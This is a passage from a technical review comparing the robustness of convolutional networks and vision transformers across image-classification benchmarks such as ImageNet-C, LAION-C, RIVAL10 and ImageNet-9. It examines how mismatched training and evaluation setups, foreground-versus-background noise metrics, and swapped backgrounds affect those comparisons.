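Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) followed up this work in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* and came to the opposite view of attention. They trained every network with the same 300-pass DeiT recipe and kept the amount of computation similar. DeiT-S still did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, scoring 42.8 against 51.2, where lower is better. Four modernized ResNets matched DeiT-S in clean accuracy, at 79.6% to 80.0%, but did worse on ImageNet-C, scoring 47.7 to 50.1.

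Wang and colleagues then copied parts of the transformer other than attention into these CNNs, and three changes helped. The most effective was replacing the small overlapping filters of a ResNet's first layer with separate patches like a ViT's. The table shows the effect on one of the modernized ResNets.

| First layer | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 80.0% | 47.7 |
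| 4-pixel patches | 80.2% | 48.8 |
| 8-pixel patches | 79.8% | 45.4 |
| 16-pixel patches | 77.9% | 42.5 |

With 16-pixel patches, this CNN lost two points on clean images but did slightly better than DeiT-S on ImageNet-C, possibly because a filter covering 256 pixels averages out random errors in single pixels.

Larger filters in the later layers also helped, though the gains shrank as the filters approached 13 pixels wide. The third change was to remove most of the activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) and some of the normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values. The choice of which to remove mattered a great deal. In one network, keeping only the first of three activation functions in each block lowered the ImageNet-C score from 49.0 to 46.6, but keeping only the last raised it to 65.1.

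Robust-ResNet, which combines all three changes and has no attention, scored 42.3 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, against 42.8 for DeiT-S. It led by more on ImageNet-R (45.9% against 41.9%) and on sketches (33.0% against 29.1%). The half-point difference on ImageNet-C is best treated as a tie, especially since Wang and colleagues selected design changes by their effect on these same benchmarks and left DeiT-S unchanged. However, the shared training recipe came from DeiT and probably suited the transformer better. A CNN can evidently match a transformer of this size without attention, but it needed architectural changes to do so.

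### Each network at its best

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected to equalizing training recipes. Bai and colleagues had shortened DeiT's training and dropped some of its augmentation and regularization, which made it a weaker network than anyone would use. Pinto and colleagues matched only the pretraining data and kept each network's original recipe. They used existing networks trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet: six BiT models (enlarged ResNets), three ConvNeXts (CNNs that borrow many design choices from transformers), two ViTs and two Swins.

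They tested natural shifts and did not use ImageNet-C, so their results don't directly test the claims about corruption. The table gives accuracy for five of the networks.

| | Parameters (millions) | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 75.4% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7% | 59.6% | 49.7% | 74.7% | 45.1% |
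| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3% | 64.6% | 58.2% | 76.8% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8% | 64.2% | 59.5% | 76.7% | 48.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4% | 61.5% | 47.1% | 74.3% | 46.0% |

ConvNeXt-B is more accurate than Swin-B on all four shifts, and ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are within 1.3 points of each other on each shift. ViT-L/16 has the most parameters of the five networks but is less accurate than both L networks on every shift. In this comparison, transformers have no general advantage in accuracy under shift.

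Earlier work had also credited transformers with better calibration, meaning that a network's confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the images into bins by the network's confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

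Here $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. On clean images, the two ViTs have the lowest ECE (1.4% and 1.8%), the ConvNeXts range from 2.3% to 2.9%, and Swin-L and Swin-B have 5.5% and 8.4%. On ImageNet-R, the order of the three families reverses, with both Swins near 2%, the ConvNeXts at 2.6% to 3.0%, and the ViTs at 3.1% and 5.2%. The two transformer families are at opposite ends of both rankings, so attention can't be what determines calibration.

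Swin's improvement in calibration under shift may also be less impressive than it looks. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so if Swin was underconfident on clean images, a fall in accuracy alone would shrink the gap.

Pinto and colleagues also tested simplicity bias, the tendency to learn an easy cue and ignore a harder one that is just as informative. They joined each picture of a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, and trained the networks to tell the two combinations apart, which either half was enough to do. At test time, they replaced either the photographs or the digits with random ones. With random photographs, 12 of the 13 networks stayed above 99% accuracy, and with random digits they fell to about 48%, close to chance. ViT-L/16 was a slight exception, at 95.7% and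 52.8%. The transformers also relied mainly on the digit, even though attention can draw on the whole image from the first layer.

### How mismatches produce false differences

In some comparisons from the same studies, a single mismatch makes the transformer look better. The table shows each comparison beside a fairer version of the same test.

| Mismatch and test | Transformer looks better | After correction |
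|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, ImageNet-R | Swin-B with ImageNet-21k 59.8%, ConvNeXt-B without it 51.7% | Both with it: Swin-B 59.8%, ConvNeXt-B 62.5% |
| Augmentation, texture patches | DeiT-S with strong augmentation 47.7%, ResNet-50 with none 19.7% | Both with it: DeiT-S 47.7%, ResNet-50 48.6% |
| Image preparation, ImageNet-A | ViT-B/16 24.2%, BiT-R50x1 11.0% | Recommended settings: ViT-B/16 23.3%, BiT-R50x1 26.9% |
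| Resolution, ImageNet-A | ViT-L/16 at 384 pixels 63.1%, ConvNeXt-L at 224 pixels 58.2% | Both at 384 pixels: ViT-L/16 63.1%, ConvNeXt-L 66.5% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k adds 11 points to ConvNeXt-B's score on ImageNet-R and 13 to Swin-B's. The two models differ by only 3 points when both are pretrained this way and by 4.5 when neither is. Pinto and colleagues found unequal pretraining in Morrison and colleagues' study, which compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with CNNs trained on ImageNet alone.

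Bai and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT against an attack that places four patches of misleading texture on an image, covering at most a tenth of it. ResNet-50's accuracy was 19.7%, 28 points below DeiT's. DeiT's training included CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of one training image into another, which helps a model learn to ignore such patches. Adding CutMix alone to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, so the gap came from training rather than architecture.

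Preparing images identically for every network put the BiT networks at a disadvantage in tests by Pinto and colleagues. They first shrank every picture to 256 pixels and cropped it to the central 224, then repeated the tests with the software library's recommended settings for each network. Accuracy hardly changed for the ViTs, Swins and ConvNeXts, but it improved greatly for the BiT networks. The largest BiT rose from 78.2% to 84.5% on clean images and from 30.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is also biased against ResNets, because its makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

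Models are hard to match by size. Morrison and colleagues' error figure fell by 16 points from the smallest Swin to the largest, so comparing ResNet-50 with Swin-L mixes the effects of size and design. Matching parameter counts only partly solves this. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have nearly the same number of parameters, but ViT-L/16 cuts the image into smaller patches, needs four times the computation and is more accurate. A model with more parameters can also perform worse, since ConvNeXt-B beats the largest BiT network almost everywhere with less than a tenth of its parameters.

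Higher clean accuracy can be mistaken for robustness, as with AlexNet and ResNet-50, but matching models on clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. DeiT-S gained 3.0 points when trained with Wang and colleagues' longer recipe instead of Bai and colleagues' short one, while ResNet-50 gained only 1.5. The two models were equally accurate in Bai and colleagues' study partly because the short recipe limited the transformer more.

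### When the training images already contain the corruptions

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that web-scale training sets already contain ImageNet-C's corruptions. They searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, for the corruptions' names and easily found similar images. They also measured the test sets' distance from LAION with FID, which compares the statistics of features that a network extracts from two image collections. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for their own test set, LAION-C. The larger distance supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but it doesn't measure how much any network has learned from the blurred or compressed pictures in its training data.

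LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, at five strengths each, to 4,368 ImageNet test photographs in 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and tool. Li and colleagues tested 58 models on it and collected 11,400 judgments of distorted pictures from 19 people in a laboratory. The table gives accuracy for the best human observer and for a CNN and a transformer with the same clean accuracy, 88.6%, both pretrained on LAION-2B, another web collection.

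| Distortion | What it does to the image | ConvNeXt-XXL | ViT-H | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.0% | 45.2% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws everything in short bent strokes | 53.4% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 71.8% | 69.8% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 77.4% | 88.2% | 63.4% |
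| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 52.2% | 64.4% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 20.8% | 24.6% | 35.7% |
| Mean | | 54.8% | 57.3% | 55.2% |

Scores spread out far more on LAION-C than on older benchmarks. The best network, a very large transformer called EVA-G, reaches 67.5%, while a well-trained ResNet-50 gets 19.9% despite 81.2% on clean images. Across nine networks pretrained on LAION-2B, the standard deviation was about 27 points on LAION-C and averaged about 10 on other shifted test sets. Low scores alone don't prove that the distortions are new to the networks, because Li and colleagues deliberately made the strongest level so hard that either people or a ViT-B could only guess.

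The change in rankings matters more for comparing architectures. Among 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall's tau of 0.66. This statistic is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, so, ignoring ties, the network that did better on ImageNet-C did worse on LAION-C in about 17% of pairs.

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on training images with the six distortions, its mean accuracy rose from 57% to 88% without any change to its architecture. Part of a web-trained transformer's lead over a CNN trained only on ImageNet could likewise come from distorted images in its training data. Such images may also have helped the ViTs that Bhojanapalli and colleagues pretrained on JFT-300M, but their ResNets were pretrained on the same data, so this would explain the ViTs' lead only if ViTs learn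 more from such images.

The convolutional network ConvNeXt-XXL and the transformer ViT-H differ by 2.5 points on average, less than the 3 points that Li and colleagues treat as statistically significant. Some individual gaps are much larger, with ConvNeXt-XXL 8 points ahead on mosaics and ViT-H 11 to 12 points ahead on the checkerboard and geometric shapes. Li and colleagues suggest that attention and patch-based processing help with uneven lighting. However, the 11-point gap could easily have a cause other than attention. ViT-H also had an extra stage of fine-tuning, and two ViT-B networks with almost equal clean accuracy but different patch sizes and training data are 17 points apart on the checkerboard.

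### What to hold fixed, and what remains

In a fair comparison, both networks have the same pretraining data and augmentation, use similar amounts of computation, and receive images at the resolution each was built for. The comparison reports accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, using corruptions that appear in neither training set.

No choice for the rest of the training recipe suits both architectures equally. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S to withstand adversarial attacks, the CNN's usual recipe cut DeiT-S's clean accuracy by 6.6 points, and the transformer's optimizer made ResNet-50's training collapse. The safest course is to run the comparison twice, once with a shared recipe and once with the best recipe for each network, and to attribute to the architecture only the differences that appear both times.

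DeiT-S's lead over the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C comes closest to passing this test. With the same training data and similar model sizes, the lead was 9.9 points when the models used separate training recipes and 8.4 when they shared one. Robust-ResNet closes this gap without attention, so the gap is specific to these two designs.

Transformers do not need huge datasets to become robust. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ViTs did badly when trained on ImageNet alone, but DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 with no other data, so the training recipe can compensate for a smaller dataset. Among modern models of equal size, ConvNeXt-B does slightly better than Swin-B on natural shifts, with or without ImageNet-21k pretraining, and the difference almost disappears at size L.

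Studies that match training have so far shown more about overall scores than about where each architecture fails. Wang and colleagues' headline scores average over all the corruption types, and Pinto and colleagues did not test corruptions at all. ViT's weakness on contrast and Swin's on JPEG compression, which held at every size in Malik and colleagues' data, could therefore still result from training rather than architecture.

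## Noise on the object against noise on its surroundings: RIVAL10

ImageNet-C damages the whole picture, so an error on a noisy photograph could come from damage to the object or to its surroundings. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* by adding noise to one region at a time. They had found photographs on which noise around the object hurt accurate classifiers more than noise on the object. Noise on the object does more harm on average, but these exceptions were surprisingly common, and more so for some networks than for others.

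### Photographs with outlines

The experiment required knowing which pixels belong to the object, and ImageNet's labels don't include that, so Moayeri and colleagues built RIVAL10. It contains 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Each class merges two ImageNet classes, such as ocean liners and container ships for the ship class.

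Every photograph has an outline of the whole object and labels for 18 attributes, such as beak, horns, wheels and floppy ears. Paid workers marked the attributes and then outlined them. The outlines are good but not exact. On photographs with known outlines, the overlap between the worker's outline and the correct one averaged about three quarters of the total area the two covered. Some noise meant for the background therefore probably falls on the edge of the object, and some meant for the object probably falls on the background.

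The main comparison covered 17 networks, with four more for side experiments. The table lists some of them.

| Network | Training | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy on RIVAL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | 24 | 99.1% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels, adversarial | 24 | 93.8% |
| SimCLR (ResNet-50) | ImageNet without labels, contrastive | 24 | 93.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Images with text, contrastive | 24 | 96.3% |
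| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text, contrastive | 86 | 99.2% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 22 | 99.0% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet, strong augmentation | 22 | 99.3% |

Adversarial training replaces the training images with copies slightly altered to make the network fail. Contrastive training teaches a network to represent matching inputs similarly and other inputs differently. In SimCLR the matching inputs are two altered copies of one image, and in CLIP they are an image and its caption.

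Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new final layer on RIVAL10's 21,178 training images. This layer turns the network's features, the numbers computed just before the final layer, into scores for the ten classes. All the networks then exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images. Freezing preserves what a network learned earlier, but the new layer also learns from the backgrounds in RIVAL10. For example, water helps to distinguish ships from frogs, though it was little help in the earlier training for distinguishing ocean liners from container ships. Some of the background reliance in this test may therefore come from the new layer.

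### How RFS works

Let $x$ be an image with colour values from 0 to 1, and let $M$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the object's outline and 0 outside it. The two noisy versions of the image are

$$x_{fg} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot M), \qquad x_{bg} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot (1 - M))$$

The value of the noise $n$ at each point is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The symbol $\odot$ means point-by-point multiplication, so the mask removes the noise from one region. Clipping sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

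Moayeri and colleagues used seven noise levels, from $\sigma = 30/255$ to $210/255$ in equal steps. For each test image they drew the noise ten times per level and region, for about 350,000 trials per network. They chose Gaussian noise because it preserves the image's content, but it preserves less at the highest levels. At $\sigma = 210/255$, clipping sets more than half of the colour values in the noisy region to their minimum or maximum.

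Let $a_{fg}$ be a network's accuracy with noise on the foreground, $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background, and $m$ the mean of the two. The gap $a_{bg} - a_{fg}$ is positive when noise on the object does more harm. How large it can get depends on $m$. If $m$ is at most 0.5, the gap is largest when $a_{fg} = 0$ and $a_{bg} = 2m$, so it cannot exceed $2m$. If $m$ is above 0.5, the limit is $a_{bg} = 1$, which leaves $a_{fg} = 2m - 1$ and a gap of $2(1 - m)$. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is the actual gap divided by the largest possible one:

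$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(m,\, 1 - m)}$$

It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means that noise does equal harm in both regions. Here are three invented networks.

| $a_{fg}$ | $a_{bg}$ | Gap | Largest possible gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The first two networks have the same gap, but the first comes closer to the largest gap that its mean accuracy allows. The third network tolerates noise well, so it loses little accuracy wherever the noise falls, and its gap is bound to be small. Comparing it with the first network by raw gap would be misleading, because in both networks noise on the object causes twice as many errors as noise on the background (40% against 20% in the first, 4% against 2% in the third), and both score 0.33.

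This follows from the formula. When $m$ is above 0.5, we can rewrite it in terms of the error rates $e_{fg} = 1 - a_{fg}$ and $e_{bg} = 1 - a_{bg}$:

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{e_{fg} - e_{bg}}{e_{fg} + e_{bg}}$$

Those error rates include the mistakes that the network makes without any noise, which count equally in both rates and pull the score towards 0. For example, a network should score 1 if background noise doesn't reduce its accuracy and noise on the object cuts it to 80%. But it would score 0.91 with ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 99.1%, and only 0.53 with Robust ResNet-50's 93.8%.

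### Which networks scored low

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, much lower than ordinary ResNets, and SimCLR had the next lowest. Contrastive training lowered RFS in both architecture families, as the CLIP networks also scored below their counterparts trained on labels. The low RFS of the adversarially trained networks surprised Moayeri and colleagues because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

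The adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR were also among the least accurate networks on clean images, so their ordinary errors probably lowered their scores somewhat. These errors can't be the main reason the adversarially trained networks scored low, because a Robust ResNet-50 trained against a weaker attack had 97.3% clean accuracy, and the strength of the attack made little difference to RFS.

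There is a theoretical reason to expect this result. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed linear models that can use both core features, which belong to the object, and spurious features, which only accompany it. Adversarial training made these models rely more on the spurious features when the attack was limited by the sum of its absolute changes (L1) or by their Euclidean length (L2).

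To see why, suppose one object feature and one background feature each equal the correct output. A model can put a weight of 1 on the object feature, or 0.5 on each. Both give the same answer on clean data. But an L2 attack of size $\varepsilon$ can move the first model's output by $\varepsilon$ and the second's by only $0.71\varepsilon$, so adversarial training favours spreading the weight. Spreading the weight brings no benefit here against an L∞ attack, which limits the change to each feature separately. This agrees with the paper's finding that L∞ training increases reliance on spurious features only when they have a larger scale than the core ones. The Robust ResNets in the RIVAL10 experiment were trained against L2 attacks, but they are far from linear, so the theory offers a plausible cause without proving it.

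### Transformers at different noise levels

As the noise level increased, RFS rose in transformers and stayed mostly flat in ResNets. At low noise, transformers sometimes scored below ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers give less weight to a region as it becomes more corrupted.

Some of the rise in RFS could come from counting errors the network also makes on clean images. For example, in a network with 1% clean error, noise on the object might always add twice as much error as noise on the background. Mild noise might add 1 point of error on the object and 0.5 on the background, for totals of 2% and 1.5% and an RFS of 0.14. Strong noise might add 20 points and 10, for totals of 21% and 11% and an RFS of 0.31. The score more than doubles even though the ratio of added errors stays the same. This effect would be stronger for transformers, which were generally more robust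 to noise than ResNets, because clean errors would make up more of their total at low noise levels. Subtracting each network's clean error before computing RFS would show how much of the rise remains.

RFS doesn't depend on attention alone. DeiT scored much lower than ViT, although the two share an architecture and came in the same sizes, so the gap comes from how they were trained. Moayeri and colleagues attribute it to DeiT's heavy augmentation, but the ViTs had also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and either difference could be responsible.

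In the other comparison, ViTs with 32-by-32-pixel patches had a lower RFS than ViTs with 16-by-16-pixel patches. A larger patch is more likely to straddle the object's outline, so the network encodes background noise together with part of the object. That would lower RFS even if the network made no use of the background.

### Ships and birds

RFS depended greatly on the class of the object. Moayeri and colleagues computed RFS for single images by replacing accuracy with the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For some classes, background noise often did more harm than noise on the object, in several kinds of network. In the text, they name these classes as ships and cats, but in the caption of the accompanying figure and a later passage about it, they name ships and birds, so "cats" is probably a slip. The differences between classes were smaller for transformers, and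 ViTs kept a high foreground sensitivity in every class.

Water and coasts appear to act as cues for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had already found similar cues by adding noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ to things that accompany an object. Noise on the fingers lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on band aids by 41.5 points, and noise on the flowers lowered its accuracy on butterflies by 21.5 points.

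RIVAL10's ten very different classes may not be representative of harder tasks. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that a harder task could make networks rely either more on the object's details or more on any other information available. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) later provided object outlines for 15 ImageNet classes with very strong spurious cues. It reuses RFS alongside saliency maps and tests that remove part of the image, and networks relied on spurious features far more than they did on RIVAL10. The objects were also smaller and less centred, which the researchers consider a cause of the greater reliance. A small object has fewer pixels to recognise it by, so the effects of object size and strong cues are hard to separate in this comparison.

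### Does harm from background noise mean use of the background?

Reading RFS as a measure of reliance assumes that noise in a region the network does not use has no effect. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) states this assumption explicitly. It can be false, because noise, like a black shape placed over part of a picture, adds something new that the network has to process.

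Noise on the background can change a ResNet's label even if the background contributed nothing to the answer on the clean image, because the network's final features are averages over all positions in the image. Suppose a feature that counts towards "bird" is 8 on the quarter of the image that the bird fills and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 2. A feature that counts towards "frog" is 0 everywhere. Noise on the background then raises the frog feature to 4 on the other three quarters, so its average becomes 3. If the two features have equal weight, the label changes from bird to frog.

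Attention can spread noise too, but its weights depend on what the patches contain, so a transformer can in principle learn to give noisy patches little weight, whereas an average over positions weights them all equally. A difference in RFS between a ResNet and a ViT could therefore come from how well each model limits the spread of noise.

Moayeri and colleagues ran two further tests. The first addressed the size of the regions. Equal noise on every pixel gives the larger region more noise in total, which may be why the background seemed important in photographs of small objects. They therefore repeated the experiment with the same total noise, measured as Euclidean length, in both regions. If an object fills a tenth of the picture, this makes the noise on each object pixel three times as strong as the noise on each background pixel. The results were nearly identical, apart from slightly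 smaller differences between classes, so a bias towards the larger region does not explain which networks scored low. The test does not show whether the noise spreads, because noise can spread whether or not it is scaled to the size of the region.

In the other test they replaced the entire background with uniform grey. Robust ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, and transformers did well. So the robust ResNets score low even without random noise. But a uniform grey background is as unfamiliar to a network as noise is, and may mislead it as the black squares misled ResNet-50 in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

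Moayeri and colleagues then trained a new final layer on images with grey backgrounds. If a network's features still describe the object well, such a layer can learn to use them and ignore the rest. This worked only for transformers, because the ResNets' features did not hold enough information about the object. Either the grey background had disrupted the ResNets' features for the object, or those features had never described the object well without its context. Only the second would mean that ResNets rely on the background. Moayeri and colleagues lean towards the first, concluding that a shift in one region affects a ResNet's processing of undamaged regions more than a transformer's. If they are right, RFS overstates how much ResNets use backgrounds.

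They also greyed out single attributes, such as the wheels or the horns. Accuracy usually fell by less than 1%, and by about 3.5% on average for the worst-affected group, the CLIP ResNets. They took this to mean that attributes people find informative matter little to classifiers. A safer reading is that the attributes can substitute for each other, since a linear classifier given only the list of 18 attributes reached 93.3% accuracy.

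More recent evidence shows that corrupting the background can harm a model that hardly uses it. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) examined 72 models on ImageNet-9, which shows the same object on different backgrounds. It selected pairs of pictures for which changing the background altered the model's score by less than 0.02, so the content of the background hardly mattered. Other corruptions of the background still changed the predicted class for some of these pairs, or moved the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20. Under Singla and colleagues' assumption, these models would count as using the background.

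The same study compared two ways of gradually revealing the pictures, blending in the whole image or adding it region by region. The region-by-region method raised the models' total response by nearly 80%. Nearly all of the increase came from responses that opposed the background's final effect or appeared where there was no final effect. Rankings of the models by total response hardly agreed between the two methods, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order. *DECAF* did not target RFS, which compares two regions and so cancels some of a model's general fragility. Still, its results are a reason to check a ranking by RFS with a second kind of damage before trusting it.

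### What saliency maps missed

A saliency map scores each pixel by how much it appears to influence the network's answer. It needs no noise and may show whether the network uses the background. Moayeri and colleagues made maps with GradCAM, a popular method that scores pixels from 0 to 1. They kept the pixels that scored at least 0.5 and measured how well these matched the object's outline.

The match was similar across network types, despite their large differences in RFS. Four other measures of the match didn't separate the networks consistently either. CLIP ViTs scored low throughout, which fits their low RFS, but Robust ResNets matched the outlines well and had the lowest RFS.

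Moayeri and colleagues fairly conclude that saliency maps give an incomplete picture, but the disagreement between the maps and RFS is also a reason not to take RFS at face value. A network that bases its answer on the object but is disrupted by noise elsewhere in the image would produce the same combination of a good map and a low RFS. The maps are too unreliable to show whether this is happening. In a transformer, for example, attention may have moved information between patches, so the evidence may not have come from the highlighted patch.

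Saliency maps did show, as the noise tests had, that classes differ. Moayeri and colleagues also used them to find suspicious photographs. They sorted the images by how little the highlighted pixels were concentrated on the object, and found the water, branches and bird feeders this way. Noise alone could have shown that the background mattered for ships, but not that water was the likely reason.

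### Test images from the training set

RIVAL10's photographs come from both the training and validation images of ImageNet. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the 20 classes behind RIVAL10 can supply at most 1,000 of the 5,308 images in RIVAL10's test set. The ImageNet networks must therefore have trained on at least 81% of the test set.

Moayeri and colleagues mention the overlap and say they were studying what information the networks use, not how accurate they are. But memorization could also affect which information they use. A network that has memorized a photograph may recover its label from any intact part, which would make it more tolerant of noise in either region. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower RFS.

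The overlap also differs between the groups. Ordinary ResNets trained on these photographs with their labels, SimCLR trained on them without labels, and CLIP trained on a different collection. This difference may partly explain the lower RFS of contrastive networks. The comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets is safer because both trained on the same images and labels. Repeating the test on new photographs would remove the problem, but someone would have to outline the objects in them.

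### RFS on all 1,000 classes

Singla and colleagues extended the method to all of ImageNet. They adapted RFS into relative core sensitivity (RCS), which has the same formula but uses soft masks instead of hand-drawn outlines. An adversarially trained network generated the masks, and workers judged whether the feature behind each mask was part of the object. They tested 42 models on 226,946 images, with noise only at $\sigma = 0.25$.

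Adversarial training again lowered the score of ResNets, from 0.44 to 0.38. This is the best-supported finding from RIVAL10, since it held with other classes and other masks. Models with almost the same clean accuracy again differed under noise. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were 0.37 points apart on clean images but 9.23 points apart with noise outside the object.

Transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional networks 0.41, so Singla and colleagues concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features. RIVAL10 had given a mixed result, in which transformers were sometimes behind at low noise but improved as it increased. The two results can be reconciled because Singla and colleagues tested only $\sigma = 0.25$, which is close to the second-lowest of RIVAL10's seven levels, and a single low level cannot show whether transformers would have caught up at higher ones. The averages also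 combine models trained in different ways, and CLIP ViTs, which were used without any training on ImageNet's labels, had the lowest score.

Singla and colleagues then tried to raise the score by training ResNet-50 with noise outside the object in some batches, a penalty on the network's sensitivity to pixels there, or both.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise outside the object | RCS |
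|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the object | 73.7% | 59.2% | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 0.76 |

Using both methods together raised RCS by 0.14 without changing the architecture, not much less than the gap of 0.18 between transformers and convolutional networks. But RCS is measured by adding noise, so a network trained on noisy backgrounds may have learned to tolerate background noise while still using an intact background as much as before. The penalty involves no noise, and on its own it left RCS almost unchanged, with a difference well within the variation between training runs.

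Photographs without the object avoid this ambiguity, because a network that still gives the object's label must be using something else in the picture. *Corner Cases* (2025) painted the object out and found that networks could still predict classes such as snorkel, bobsled, volleyball and canoe. Painting can leave traces of the object, however. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used real photographs that show a cue but not the object, and checked whether a classifier gave them a lower probability for the class than it gave real examples. The cues heavily influenced all the models trained only on ImageNet. The researchers concluded that the problem lies mainly in the training images and not in the classifier.

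## Swapped backgrounds and conflicting textures

Swapping one natural cue for another, such as using the background from a different photograph, partly avoids the disturbance that noise causes. The picture then contains evidence for two classes, and the network's answer shows which had more influence.

### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs from 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They called this dataset ImageNet-9 and made several edited versions of it.

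| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of the background | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class on the list |

Backgrounds carry a lot of information about the class. Networks trained only on pictures without the object still labelled 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this may come from the shape of the covered rectangle, which reveals the object's size. A network trained on objects against a black background got about 23% on background-only pictures.

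To measure how much a background misleads a network when the object is present, Xiao and colleagues defined the background gap:

$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both contain pasted objects with rough edges, so comparing accuracy on the two should largely cancel out the effect of the editing. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 96.2% on the original photographs to 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Only 6.0 of the 19.9 points lost on Mixed-Rand depend on the class of the background. The rest comes from the pasting, or from backgrounds that belong to the right class but don't suit the object, such as a forest behind a penguin.

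| Network | Training classes | Original | Background only (Only-BG-T) | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3s | ImageNet's 1,000 | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet's 1,000 | 95.6% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet's 1,000 | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | ImageNet's 1,000 | 95.8% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
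| ResNet-50 | Nine broad classes | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | Nine broad classes | 97.2% | 45.1% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |

EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 are 0.4 points apart on the ordinary ImageNet test (77.2% and 77.6%) but 8.5 points apart on Mixed-Rand. Training makes as large a difference as the choice of network. ResNet-50 has a gap of 14.3 points when trained on the nine broad classes and 6.0 points when trained on all of ImageNet.

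Xiao and colleagues could not explain this gap. Splitting each broad class into 16 finer ones narrowed it by only 2.3 points, and adding more training images of the same classes hardly changed it. ImageNet's other classes may help, because a network that has learned a separate class for daisies would be less likely to treat a daisy as evidence for an insect.

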